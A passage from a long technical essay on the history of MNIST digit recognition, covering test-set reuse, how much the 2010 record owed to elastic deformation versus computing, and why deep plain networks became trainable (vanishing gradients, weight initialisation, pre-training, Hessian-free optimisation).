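| VGG-11, another modern convolutional network | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Committee of three convolutional networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

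Every system did worse on the new digits. The error rates of the neural networks in the table rose by 24 to 43%. Nobody seems to have tested the 2010 network on the new digits, but a similar rise would put its error rate between 0.43% and 0.50%.

Reuse probably does not explain the whole rise. The released digits were not a random draw from the full test set, and the 48 census employees who wrote the neat half may have been neater than most. Nearest neighbours, which has little to tune besides the number of neighbours, also did slightly worse, though its rise is within the margin of error.

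The ranking of the systems held up much better than the scores, which Yadav and Bottou attribute to comparing classifiers on the same digits. In their example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170, with 40 errors unique to the first and 10 to the second. The second classifier's lead would remain convincing even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin around the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point either way, too wide to separate the two.

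Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt offer another explanation, which Allouah and Duchi (2026) examine in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* If researchers respond only to convincing improvements on the best score so far, most attempts give them no information about the test set that they could exploit. Allouah and Duchi show that this protection can weaken when a benchmark has many scores and therefore many possible winners. MNIST is safer because it has only one score. Still, the records of 0.40%, 0.39% and 0.35% were hardly convincing improvements on one another, and researchers cited them as progress anyway.

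The ranking is least reliable when the gaps are small. In the table above, VGG-11 makes 37 errors on the released digits and ResNet-18 makes 41. The 2010 network and its predecessor also differed by four errors, at nearly the same error rate. On the 50,000 new digits the order reverses, with error rates of 0.53% for VGG-11 and 0.51% for ResNet-18.

### Where the scores stand now

The record error rate kept falling after 2010, to 0.23% by 2012, and is now almost zero. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) gives the best published accuracy as 99.91%, or nine errors, compared with an estimated human error rate of about 0.2%. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) cites 99.87%, or four more errors, and calls MNIST "effectively a solved" problem.

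An and colleagues reached 99.91% by combining the votes of nine convolutional networks, using the test set at every stage of the selection. They saved each network at the epoch where it did best on the test set, grouped the networks in threes, and then looked for the best combination among the groups with the highest test scores. Random combinations of the saved networks averaged 99.81%, or 19 errors. A single network of their best design made about 31 errors on average over the later epochs, not far from the 2010 record of 35.

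Nine errors is also fewer than the 15 labels that the crowd workers rejected, so the winning committee must have given the official answer for at least six of those digits. Perhaps it had learned labelling habits that the training and test sets share, or perhaps the selection favoured networks that happened to match the wrong labels. Either way, a lower error rate at this level does not necessarily mean that a network recognises digits better.

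A few digits also make little practical difference. If errors were independent, a system with single-digit error rate *e* would misread a five-digit postcode with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)⁵. At 0.35% that is about 17 codes in a thousand, and at 0.39% about 19. The formula is only a rough guide. When Wagstaff assembled test postcodes, each written by one person, a convolutional network with 0.83% error on single digits misread 3.0% of them, while the formula gives 4.1%. A system's error rate on whole numbers depends on which digits it confuses and how often those digits occur, and a single MNIST score includes neither.

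The 2010 result therefore supports a weaker claim than "significantly better". A test of 10,000 digits is too small to separate the plain network from the best convolutional networks. Within two standard errors, its true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.13 percentage points higher than the 2006 record holder's to 0.21 points lower. It clearly beat the earlier plain networks, and this lead doesn't depend on one lucky run, because all five of the 2010 networks made fewer than 50 errors and the best earlier one had made 70.

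## How much of the gain came from deformed images and how much from computing?

The 2010 network made 35 errors, while the best earlier plain network, which Simard and colleagues trained in 2003, made 70. The new network needed more computing power because it had about 18 times as many weights and five hidden layers instead of one, and it trained for far longer. But both networks also relied on deformed training images, from which the plain networks of 1998 had gained little. Separating the two effects requires comparing the scores of pairs of plain networks, from 1998 onwards, that differ in as few respects as possible.

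### The case against large plain networks

In 1989 Le Cun, Boser and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained an early convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* ruled out a plain network because one powerful enough to tell the digits apart would have "far too many parameters to be able to generalize correctly". The group aimed to use as few independent weights as possible without giving up too much of what the network could compute. The final network, pruned from a design with four times as many independent weights, had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights.

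The 1989 network was trained on 9,840 images, nearly four for every weight. The record network of 2010 had about 200 weights for every MNIST training image, so by the 1989 rule it should have failed.

By 1998 LeCun and colleagues had softened this view, and objected mainly to the number of training images a big plain network would need. Such a network shares no weights between positions, so it would have to learn the same stroke detector separately for each place where the stroke can appear, and the training images would have to cover all those places.

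They also had a conjecture about why oversized networks did not fail as badly as expected from the theory. Training starts from small weights, for which the S-shaped curve is almost a straight line, so the network behaves much like a single layer with little capacity. Its capacity grows with the weights, so training goes through simple solutions before complicated ones. They called this "self-regularization" and said that it needed better theory and more evidence.

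### How elastic deformation makes new digits

Simard and colleagues supplied the missing images by computer. Their elastic deformation works in four steps:

1. For every pixel of the new image, the program draws two random numbers between −1 and 1, one for a horizontal shift and one for a vertical shift.
2. It smooths both sets of numbers with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) average, so that neighbouring pixels get similar shifts. The setting *σ* is the width of the bell in pixels.
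3. It multiplies all the shifts by a strength *α*.
4. For each pixel, it goes to the shifted position in the original image and takes the grey level there.

The shifted position usually falls between pixels, so the program has to interpolate. In the example that Simard and colleagues give, the pixel at (0, 0) has a shift of 1.75 to the right and 0.5 downwards. The four pixels around that position have the grey levels 3 and 7 in the upper row, and 5 and 9 in the lower row. The position lies three quarters of the way from left to right and halfway between the rows:

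$$3 + 0.75\,(7-3) = 6, \qquad 5 + 0.75\,(9-5) = 8, \qquad \frac{6+8}{2} = 7$$

The new pixel therefore gets the grey level 7. Anything outside the original image counts as background.

The amount of smoothing determines how the digit changes. With almost no smoothing, every pixel moves independently and the digit turns into noise. With very strong smoothing, all the pixels move together and the digit only changes position. With intermediate smoothing, the strokes bend and wobble. The best results came with *σ* = 4 and *α* = 34.

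One can work out how far a pixel typically moves. A random number between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√3, and the Gaussian average reduces this by a factor of 2*σ*√π. If the smoothing weights add up to 1, the typical shift in each direction is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{3}\cdot 2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.163\,\frac{\alpha}{\sigma}$$

which is about 1.4 pixels for the 2003 settings. The 2010 team used smoother and slightly gentler distortions, with a typical shift of 1.0 to 1.2 pixels.

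Simard and colleagues argued for this approach on the general ground that it is easy to write a program that distorts a digit, but very hard to write one that recognises a digit despite any distortion. So they wrote the distorting program and left recognition to the learning algorithm. The finished network is no slower, because whatever it has learned about distortions is in its weights.

Deformation does put knowledge about images into the system, though. The program that deforms the digits uses information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would be useless on images with shuffled pixels. A plain network has no such knowledge in its design, but it gets some of it by training on deformed digits.

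### Distorted characters before 2003

Training on altered characters predates the 2010 record. *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition*, published by Yaeger, Lyon and Webb in 1996, describes the recogniser for hand-printed English in Apple's Newton, a handheld computer with a pen. The recogniser's core was a fairly standard plain network trained by backpropagation. During training, the program randomly varied the slant, rotation and proportions of the pen strokes, and a typical training run lasted 130 epochs. The paper contrasts this with earlier work on speech by Chang and Lippmann, which used a few fixed transformations to enlarge the training set once.

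So by 1996 a company was already training a plain network on a practically endless supply of altered characters for a commercial product. But Yaeger and colleagues give no evidence that this would have helped on a benchmark of single digits. They say that nearly all of their training techniques made the network slightly worse at single characters, although much better at whole words.

For MNIST, LeCun and colleagues added a fixed set of 540,000 distorted digits to the 60,000 originals, using only affine changes such as shifting, scaling and slanting. This lowered LeNet-5's error from 0.95% to 0.8%. But they kept training at 20 passes of 60,000 images each, or 1.2 million images in all, so the network trained on each of the 600,000 digits only about twice.

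### Plain-network scores from 1998 to 2011

| Year | Units in the hidden layers | No deformation | Affine only | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 300 | 4.7% | 3.6% | |
| 1998 | 1,000 | 4.5% | 3.8% | |
| 1998 | 300, 100 | 3.05% | 2.50% | |
| 1998 | 1,000, 150 | 2.95% | 2.45% | |
| 2003 | 800 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 2010 | 1,000, 500 | | | 0.49% |
| 2010 | 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 500 | | | 0.35% |
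| 2011 | 800 (mean of seven networks) | 1.80% | | 0.69% |

The elastic scores of 2010 and 2011 come from training that also included affine changes.

In 1998 the distorted images reduced the errors of plain networks by only 16 to 23%, which LeCun and colleagues called a marginal improvement for the networks with one hidden layer. In 2003 affine distortions alone reduced errors by 31%, and elastic ones by 56%. The largest drop in the table, from 4.5% in 1998 to 1.6% in 2003, came without deformed images, even though the later network trained on 50,000 digits instead of 60,000.

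The two suggested causes were longer training on faster hardware and the switch to cross-entropy. The plain networks of 1998 trained for only 10 to 20 passes. In 300 passes, for example, a network would have trained on 15 million images, more than ten times as many as in 1998.

Cross-entropy is a different measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct digit. It speeds up training because it cancels the slope *f′* in the backpropagation formula for the output units. If an output unit ranges from 0 to 1 and gives 0.99 when the target is 0, the slope of its curve there is about 0.01. With squared error, the error signal is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, so the unit's weights hardly change even though its output is badly wrong. With cross-entropy, the signal is 0.99, about a hundred times larger.

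Simard and colleagues' results with elastic distortions help to separate the two causes. Their error rate was 0.9% with squared error and 0.7% with cross-entropy, a factor of about 1.3. Even this factor is uncertain, because the gap of 20 misread digits is only 1.6 standard errors. The same factor would have cut the 1998 network's error rate from 4.5% to 3.5%, so longer training and other details of practice would have to account for most of the drop to 1.6%.

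The 2003 paper doesn't show this drop. Its results table gives a 1998 error rate of 1.6% for a plain network trained with affine distortions, and the text says that this network had 1,000 hidden units. But LeCun and colleagues report 3.8% for that case. The only 1.6% they report for a plain network is for one with 300 hidden units, trained and tested on digits that a program had first straightened. The like-for-like improvement over the five years was therefore from 3.8% to 1.1%, not from 1.6% to 1.1% as the 2003 table suggests.

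Straightening the digits, a simple calculation on each image, reduced the error of the 300-unit network from 4.7% to 1.6%. It removes the slant, so the network doesn't have to learn to ignore it, as it does when trained on deformed images. With straightened digits, a plain network in 1998 had already reached the score that a network trained without deformed images reached in 2003 after hundreds of epochs. A little preprocessing was therefore an alternative to more computing.

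### The same network with and without deformed images

The cleanest comparison is in the 2011 committee report by Cireşan and colleagues. They trained seven plain networks with 800 hidden units on the original digits, each from different random weights, and then seven more on continually deformed digits. The undeformed networks had error rates between 1.72% and 1.91%, with a mean of 1.80%. The deformed group ranged from 0.62% to 0.72%, with a mean of 0.69%. (The report also has a row labelled "Average", with 1.70% and 0.56%, but these are the scores of the two committees, whose members' outputs the team averaged.)

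Deforming the images removed 62% of the errors. The gap between the two groups is more than five times the spread within either, so chance differences in starting weights can't explain it. The team doesn't report how many epochs each group trained for. If the networks given deformed images trained longer, some of the gain came from the extra computing.

A further experiment in the same report varied the strength and smoothness of the elastic distortion. Seven networks of the same size, each with different settings, had error rates from 0.55% to 0.94%. The worst network used strong distortion with little smoothing, for a typical shift of about 1.5 pixels. The second worst used the gentlest distortion, with a typical shift of about 0.65 pixels. Each error rate comes from a single run, and the 0.55% may well have been lucky. Still, the settings made about as much difference as network size did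 in 2010, when the error fell from 0.49% to 0.35% as the networks grew from 1.3 to 12.1 million weights.

### Dividing the gain

With these scores one can split the improvement into steps. The result depends on the starting point, and on whether one counts percentage points or ratios. Percentage points count the errors that each step removed. Ratios treat every halving of the error as equally large, whether from 4% to 2% or from 0.7% to 0.35%. Because ratios multiply, their shares come from logarithms. For deformation in the 2011 comparison, for instance:

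$$\frac{\ln(1.80/0.69)}{\ln(1.80/0.35)} = \frac{0.96}{1.64} \approx 59\%$$

| Step | Error | Fall in points | Share | Ratio | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting from the 2011 networks without deformation* | | | | | |
| Deformed images | 1.80% to 0.69% | 1.11 | 77% | 2.6 | 59% |
| Larger network and other settings | 0.69% to 0.35% | 0.34 | 23% | 2.0 | 41% |
| *Starting from 1998* | | | | | |
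| Longer training, cross-entropy and other practice | 4.5% to 1.6% | 2.90 | 70% | 2.8 | 40% |
| Elastic deformation | 1.6% to 0.7% | 0.90 | 22% | 2.3 | 32% |
| Larger network, still longer training | 0.7% to 0.35% | 0.35 | 8% | 2.0 | 27% |

Deformed images therefore account for between 22% and 77% of the gain, depending on the starting point and the measure. Starting from the 2011 networks and counting points gives the highest share. Starting from 1998 and adding the first and last steps instead credits computing with 78% of the gain in points, or about two thirds in ratios. Neither calculation is wrong, but the second overstates the role of computing because its first step includes cross-entropy, which requires no extra computing. If cross-entropy accounted for a factor of 1.3, as in the elastic experiment, computing's share in ratios falls to about 58%, and other unrecorded differences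 in practice might lower it further.

The ratios seem the fairer measure, since errors get harder to remove as they become rarer. Each step divided the error by between two and three, so no single step dominates by that measure.

The teams drew different lessons. Simard and colleagues concluded that the quality of a learned system depends primarily on the size and quality of its training set. Cireşan and colleagues gave the most weight to advances in hardware, though they listed deformed images among the four things their result needed.

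### The missing experiment

All these divisions lack the large network's score without deformed images. Cireşan and colleagues report no such run in the 2010 paper. A year later they wrote that deformations had "proved essential" to keep networks with up to 12 million weights from overfitting, but again gave no score. In the notes to the small repeat, cybertronai attributes an error of about 1.6% without deformed images to the 2010 paper, but the paper contains no such figure. The repeat provides weak evidence of how much the deformed images helped. Its network of 536,000 weights reached an error of 1.17% with them and levelled off at 2.0 to 2.2% without them.

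A guess of around 1.6% for the large network is reasonable all the same. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, give 160 errors as the best published result for a standard network without deformed images, pre-training or built-in image structure. With that guess, the four combinations look like this:

| | No deformation | Deformed images |
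|---|---|---|
| 800 hidden units | 1.80% | 0.69% |
| 12.1 million weights | 1.6% (a guess) | 0.35% |

In this table, the larger network lowers the error by about a tenth without deformed images and by half with them. If the guess is right, the 1989 warning was half correct. Having too many weights for the available images would not have ruined the network, but the extra weights would have helped little.

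### Why deformed images and computing need each other

Extra computing soon stopped helping LeNet-5 when the training images stayed the same. LeCun and colleagues found that its test error settled at 0.95% after about ten passes through the undistorted digits, while its error on the training digits kept falling, to 0.35% after 19 passes. Once a network gets nearly all its training images right, their error signals are close to zero and it learns little more from them.

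Deformation removes this limit. Every epoch brings new images, so further training remains useful and a larger network has more data to learn from. The 2010 network trained on about 138 million images in total, or eleven for every weight. That is more images per weight than the 1989 network had, although deformed copies of the same 60,000 digits are much less useful than the same number of real ones.

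The benefit of deformed images also depends on computing power. A supply of 138 million images is no help when there is only enough computing power to train on one million. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues had 600,000 images and trained for the equivalent of two passes through them, which is probably one reason why distortion did so little for their plain networks. In 2011, deformation took only 3 to 10% of the total computing time on a graphics card, and most of the time went to training.

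Because of this dependence, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between deformed images and computing. Each factor's share changes with the order in which they are added, so one can only say what each adds when the other is already present. In the figures above, deformation removed 62% of a small network's errors, and a larger network with more training then removed half of the rest.

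Training on deformed images also provided most of the benefit of preprocessing. Cireşan and colleagues trained 800-unit networks on digits that a program had first scaled to a standard width. Without deformation, the six networks trained on scaled digits averaged 1.51% error, clearly better than the 1.80% without scaling. With deformation, they averaged 0.67%, hardly better than 0.69%.

Deformation can bend and tilt a seven, but it can't add a crossbar to one that lacks it. LeCun and colleagues noticed that several of the digits LeNet-5 got wrong were easy for people to read but written in a style that was rare in the training set. Recognizing those digits would require training samples from more writers.

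### Plain networks without deformed images

After 2010, researchers found other ways to keep large plain networks from overfitting. Many of them worked on a version of MNIST in which methods may not use the arrangement of the pixels. This rule excludes deformed images and convolutional networks, so the results show how much computing and better training can achieve on their own.

Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012. For each training image, the program leaves out each hidden unit with a probability of one half, so that no unit can rely on particular others being present. For testing, the program restores all the units and halves their outgoing weights to compensate. This lowered the best result from 160 errors to about 130, and also leaving out a random fifth of the pixels lowered it to about 110. Dropout, too, needed a great deal of computing. The networks had between 1.3 and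 5.6 million weights and trained for 3,000 epochs, or 180 million images, more than the 2010 network used.

Dropout may also resemble image deformation. *Dropout as data augmentation* (2015) describes a way to turn dropout's random omissions into altered input images that have nearly the same effect on the hidden units. Plain networks trained on these images without dropout did about as well as networks with dropout. On this view, dropout is another way to make new training images, but it uses no knowledge of handwriting.

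*Maxout Networks* (2013) lowered the error further, to 0.94%, by combining dropout with units that output the largest of several weighted sums. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) reached 0.78% by also penalising networks whose error changes sharply when the input changes slightly. Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues set a new record of 0.57% for this version of the task in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015). They added noise to every layer and trained a second set of layers to recover the clean values, which roughly tripled the computation for each update.

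Five years of better methods and faster machines cut the error rate of plain networks trained without deformed images by almost two thirds, from 1.6% to 0.57%. Elastic deformation had achieved nearly as much in 2003, when it cut the error rate of a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units from 1.6% to 0.7%. Convolutional networks need deformed images much less, because their design builds in knowledge about images. One in *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (2015) reached 0.24% after training on only the original 60,000 digits.

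## Why could deep plain networks be trained after all?

Deformed images kept a network with 12 million weights from overfitting, but they don't explain how backpropagation trained five or even nine hidden layers. Many researchers expected the lower layers of such a network to learn almost nothing. They had a mathematical argument for this, and experiments on MNIST seemed to confirm it.

### How error signals vanish

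In *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), a diploma thesis that Schmidhuber supervised in Munich, Hochreiter analysed the problem for recurrent networks, which feed their outputs back in at every time step. A recurrent network that runs for ten steps is in effect a ten-layer network with the same weights in every layer, so his analysis also applies to deep networks.

*The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter's later account in English, follows the error signal back along a single path. At each step, backpropagation multiplies the signal by the weight *w* of the connection and by the slope *f′* of the curve at the unit it reaches. After *q* steps the signal has changed by the factor

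$$\prod_{m=1}^{q} f'(a_m)\,w_m$$

If every term is smaller than 1, the product shrinks exponentially with *q*. Early networks commonly used the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), whose slope is never more than 0.25. With weights of 1, ten steps would reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its original size.

Larger weights don't solve the problem, because they push the sums towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate doesn't help either. It enlarges all the weight changes in the same proportion, so the changes in the distant layers remain just as small relative to the others.

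Hochreiter's experiments show how quickly this becomes serious. In one task, a recurrent network had to remember a symbol for a certain number of steps. A standard training method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a gap of four steps, but never with a gap of ten, even after five million training sequences.

A real network has many paths, though, and their contributions partly add up and partly cancel. For the logistic curve, Hochreiter could prove exponential decay only when all the weights are below 4/*n*, where *n* is the number of units. For 1,000 units that is 0.004. The proof doesn't cover the networks of Cireşan and colleagues, because their steeper curve would lower that limit to about 0.0009 and their weights started at up to 0.05. Hochreiter also noted that the expected size of the returning signal increases with the number of units, and the 2010 networks had very wide layers.

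### Deep networks that did worse than shallow ones

The best-known evidence from MNIST came in 2006 from a group in Montréal. Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, in *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, compared plain networks with one and three hidden layers, mostly of 500 to 1,000 units each. They trained some from random weights and others after unsupervised pre-training, which sets the weights one layer at a time without using labels. One version works as follows:

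1. The program takes the bottom hidden layer on its own and trains it as an auto-encoder. The layer turns the image into a set of hidden outputs, from which a temporary second layer must reconstruct the image. The difference between the two images serves as the error.
2. Once the reconstruction is good enough, the program drops the temporary layer and fixes the weights of the first. The hidden outputs then become the input for the next layer, which the program trains in the same way.
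3. When all the hidden layers have starting weights, the program adds the ten output units and trains the whole network by ordinary backpropagation on the labelled digits.

In the first two stages, the error signal passes through at most two layers of weights, so it is unlikely to vanish. Hinton's group introduced another version that replaces the auto-encoder with a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns which patterns are probable in its input.

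| Network | Training error | Test error | Test error with only 20 units in the top hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, random start | 0.004% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| Three hidden layers, random start | 0.004% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained layer by layer with labels | 0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained as auto-encoders | 0% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Three hidden layers, pre-trained as Boltzmann machines | 0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

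When training started from random weights, the deep network made 50 more test errors than the shallow one, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. Pre-training with Boltzmann machines halved the deep network's errors. These results suggested that depth was harmful without pre-training and useful with it.

The training errors don't fit the usual account of vanishing gradients very well. The network got almost all of its training digits right, though one might expect it to do badly on them if the lower layers had learned nothing. Bengio and colleagues found this "troubling" and suggested that the top hidden layer and the output layer together form a shallow network big enough to memorise the training set, even if the layers below only scramble the image.

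To test this, they reduced the top hidden layer to 20 units. The training error of the randomly initialized deep network rose from 0.004% to 0.59%, while the networks with unsupervised pre-training still made no errors. This supports the idea that the lower layers had been learning poorly. But the test error hardly changed, and even with a training error of 0.59%, the network had learned most of the training set.

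The visible failure of the full-sized networks was in generalisation, as they fitted the training digits but misread too many new ones. Training on a fresh set of deformed digits in every epoch counters this and makes it much harder for the top layers to rely on memorising. The 2006 scores therefore left open how a deep network would perform with a practically endless supply of images.

### The signal in the 2010 networks

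Whether the error signal vanishes at the start of training depends on the width of the layers, the size of the random weights and the slope of the activation function. All three are known for the 2010 networks, so one can roughly estimate whether the signal vanished. Cireşan and colleagues gave no such calculation and did not explain their success this way.

A hidden unit's error signal is its slope times a weighted sum of the signals from the *n* units above it. The starting weights are independent of one another and have a mean of zero, so on average the cross terms cancel when one squares the sum. From one layer to the next, the mean squared signal therefore changes by the factor

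$$g \approx n\,\operatorname{Var}(w)\,f'(0)^2$$

This uses the slope at zero, so it assumes that the sums are small. Weights drawn uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.05²/3 = 0.00083. The scaled hyperbolic tangent has a slope of 1.7159 × 0.6666 = 1.144 at zero. For layers of 1,000 units this gives

$$g \approx 1000 \times 0.00083 \times 1.144^2 \approx 1.09$$

In the network with nine hidden layers, the signal takes eight such steps from the top hidden layer to the bottom one and grows about 1.4-fold over them. With 100 units per layer and the same weights, *g* would be 0.11, and the signal would shrink about 7,000-fold.

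The table adds estimates for two other ways of setting the weights, both of which adapt the range to the layer's width.

| Curve | Range of starting weights | Units per layer | *g* | Signal after eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled tanh of 2010 | ±0.05 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.4 times stronger |
| Scaled tanh of 2010 | ±0.05 | 100 | 0.11 | 7,000 times weaker |
| Ordinary tanh | ±1/√*n* | any | 0.33 | 81 times weaker |
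| Logistic | ±1/√*n* | any | at most 0.02 | at least 5 million times weaker |
| Ordinary tanh | ±√(3/*n*) | any | 1 | unchanged |

The estimate for the 2010 network is somewhat too favourable. Most pixels are background, which the team coded as −1 rather than 0, so the sums in the first hidden layer are typically around 0.8. At that point the slope of the activation function is about 0.87 instead of 1.144. When the flattening in every layer is included, the estimate changes from 1.4-fold growth to a loss of roughly 40%, which is still very mild for nine hidden layers.

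In the record network, the factor *g* varies because the layers get narrower towards the top. It is 0.55, 1.09, 1.64 and 2.18 going down from the fifth hidden layer to the first. The signal grows about 1.5-fold overall, again without allowing for flattening.

By this estimate, Cireşan and colleagues chose a range that suited very wide layers. For layers of 1,000 units and their activation function, a range of ±0.048 would keep a small signal exactly constant. A poorly chosen range would probably do little harm in a network with one or two hidden layers. With nine hidden layers, a factor of 0.11 per layer instead of 1.09 makes an enormous difference.

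Avoiding vanishing gradients at the start of training depended on choosing the right initial weights, which a slow machine could have used too. Wide layers help preserve the signal, but they require more computation. Nine layers of 1,000 units have 8.86 million weights, about fifty times as many as nine layers of 100. Layers of 100 units would preserve the signal just as well with weights between −0.15 and 0.15, and using larger random numbers takes no extra computation.

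The estimate applies only to the start of training, before the weights have changed. The team also did not train a narrow deep network with the same range, which would have been the obvious way to check the estimate.

### A rule for the starting weights

The same year, Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, turned this kind of calculation into a general rule. Take a curve with slope 1 at zero and a layer with *n* units below it and *n′* units in it. On the way up, the outputs keep their size if *n* Var(*w*) = 1. On the way down, the error signals keep theirs if *n′* Var(*w*) = 1. Both can't hold when the widths differ, so Glorot and Bengio proposed a compromise, a variance of 2/(*n* + *n′*). Uniform weights then lie between

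$$-\sqrt{\frac{6}{n+n'}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{6}{n+n'}}$$

For layers of 1,000 units, the limit on the initial weights is 0.055, close to the 0.05 that Cireşan and colleagues used. For the five hidden layers of their record network, it would be between 0.037 and 0.063. The customary range of ±1/√*n* gives a limit of only 0.032 for 1,000 units. With that range, the squared signal falls to a third of its previous value at every layer.

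Glorot and Bengio tried both ranges on plain networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and no pre-training. On MNIST, the new range reduced the error of tanh networks from 1.76% to 1.64%, a difference of 12 digits that could easily be chance. The error fell much more, from 27.15% to 15.60%, on a harder task, which was to classify an endless supply of computer-drawn images showing one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses.

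The choice of curve mattered even more. Logistic networks misclassified 82.61% of the shape images, not much better than guessing among nine classes, and 2.21% of the MNIST digits. Glorot and Bengio found that the outputs of the top hidden layer quickly went to zero during training. They suspected that the random lower layers at first provide no useful information, so training pushes these outputs towards zero to keep them from affecting the prediction. The logistic curve is flat where its output is near zero, so almost no training signal reaches the layers below, whereas the tanh curve is steepest at zero. A logistic network with four hidden layers escaped from this state after about a hundred epochs, but one with five never did.

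Their analysis also shows that weights that start too small slow learning in every layer, not just the lower ones. The change in a weight depends on the error signal above it multiplied by the output below it. When weights are too small, error signals shrink on the way down and outputs shrink on the way up, and in layers of equal width the two effects balance. At the start of training, the weight changes are therefore about the same size in all layers, and all too small. Glorot and Bengio confirmed this by measurement. As training went on, the lower layers got larger gradients than the upper ones, especially with the customary range of starting weights.

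A five-layer network trained from random initial weights reached a 1.64% error rate on MNIST without deformed images. In 2006, the same laboratory had reported 2.4% for a network with three hidden layers. The training was long, with at least five million weight updates on batches of ten digits. A good single-layer network has about the same error rate on the undeformed digits, so depth was no longer visibly hurting accuracy.

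### Pre-training with endless digits

Other work from Montréal seems to contradict the 2010 record. In *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) first repeated the older comparison on MNIST, with up to 400 random starts per design. Without pre-training, the error rose once networks had more than two hidden layers, and the results varied more between starts as layers were added. These networks failed to converge with five hidden layers.

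They then tested whether pre-training was just a substitute for more data by replacing the 60,000 digits with ten million elastically deformed ones. The plain networks trained on all ten million with labels, while the pre-trained networks used 2.5 million without labels and 7.5 million with them. If pre-training only prevented overfitting, its advantage should have faded with this much data. It didn't, and plain networks with three hidden layers still did worse than plain networks with one.

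| Experiment | Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training images (millions) | Range of starting weights for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, deformed digits | Three of 1,000 | 2.8 | 10 | ±0.032 |
| Glorot and Bengio, undeformed MNIST | Five of 1,000 | 4.8 | 50 or more, with repeats | ±0.032 or ±0.055 |
| Cireşan and colleagues, network 5 | Nine of 1,000 | 8.9 | about 138 | ±0.05 |
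| Cireşan and colleagues, network 4 | Five of 2,500 to 500 | 12.1 | about 138 | ±0.05 |

The record network trained on about 14 times as many images as the networks of Erhan and colleagues and had more than four times as many weights, so its training involved about 60 times as many weight adjustments. This seems to support Cireşan and colleagues' suspicion that deep networks merely needed more training time. Erhan and colleagues used months of processor time on a cluster, so they did not lack computing power overall, but they divided it among a great many fairly short runs. The 2010 team used 15 days of graphics card time for five long ones.

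But training time can't be the whole explanation. The 2010 networks got below 1% test error after 20 to 30 epochs, or fewer than two million images. If their lower layers had been stuck, it should have shown by then, so the networks seem to have learned well from the beginning.

The starting weights and the activation curve are a more likely cause of the difference. Erhan and colleagues drew their starting weights from the usual range, and their pre-trained networks had logistic units. If their plain networks did too, the error signal would have shrunk by a factor of at least about seven between one hidden layer and the next, or about 48 across three hidden layers and 2,300 across five. That would fit the failure of the five-layer networks.

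Erhan and colleagues tested whether pre-training helps by giving the weights a better size. They pre-trained networks, recorded how the weights in each layer were distributed, and drew new random weights from the same distributions. This kept the sizes of the weights but removed the patterns that pre-training had found. With two hidden layers, the average test error was 1.69%, compared with 1.77% for the usual random start and 1.37% for real pre-training. Weight size therefore explained little of the benefit in these shallow networks. But with two hidden layers, there is only one step between them at which the signal can shrink, so the test is weak evidence about networks with five or nine.

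Their own explanation is that pre-training puts the network in a region of weight values from which it generalises well, and that backpropagation rarely moves it out of that region. As evidence, they replaced different parts of the ten million images and found that the early images influenced the finished network more than most of the later ones did.

The 2010 record contradicts the belief that deep plain networks can't be trained to a high standard without pre-training. It doesn't show that pre-training is no help. Cireşan and colleagues didn't test a pre-trained version of their networks, which might have improved on the 0.35% error rate.

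### A better method of descent

Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, also trained deep networks without pre-training, but attributed the difficulty of training them to the descent method. In a deep network, the error as a function of the weights can resemble a long, narrow valley. Backpropagation gives the direction of steepest descent, which points mostly across the valley. Large steps bounce between the walls, and small ones make almost no progress along the floor. Training then appears to have stopped at a minimum when it is only very slow.

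A second-order method also takes into account the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. Along a direction *d*, with *∇E* the slope of the error and *H* the table of its second derivatives, it moves a distance of

$$\frac{-\nabla E^{\top} d}{d^{\top} H d}$$

Where the curvature is small, as on the valley floor, the step is long. Vanishing gradients are one case of this problem, because the curvature shrinks along with the slope and the ratio of slope to curvature stays reasonable. For a network with millions of weights, *H* would have trillions of entries. Martens avoided computing it by using only products of *H* and a direction, each of which takes about as much computation as one extra backpropagation pass.

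The test problems were deep auto-encoders, which squeeze an image through a very narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The one for MNIST had seven hidden layers, narrowing from 1,000 units to 30 and widening again, with about 2.8 million weights. The one for a set of artificial curves had eleven hidden layers, with only six units in the middle. On the curves, the second-order method from a random start reached a squared reconstruction error of 0.20 on the test images, compared with 0.82 for pre-training followed by an older method. On the MNIST test digits the two were about equal, with errors of 2.78 for the second-order method and 2.72 for pre-training, though the second-order method fitted the training digits much better.

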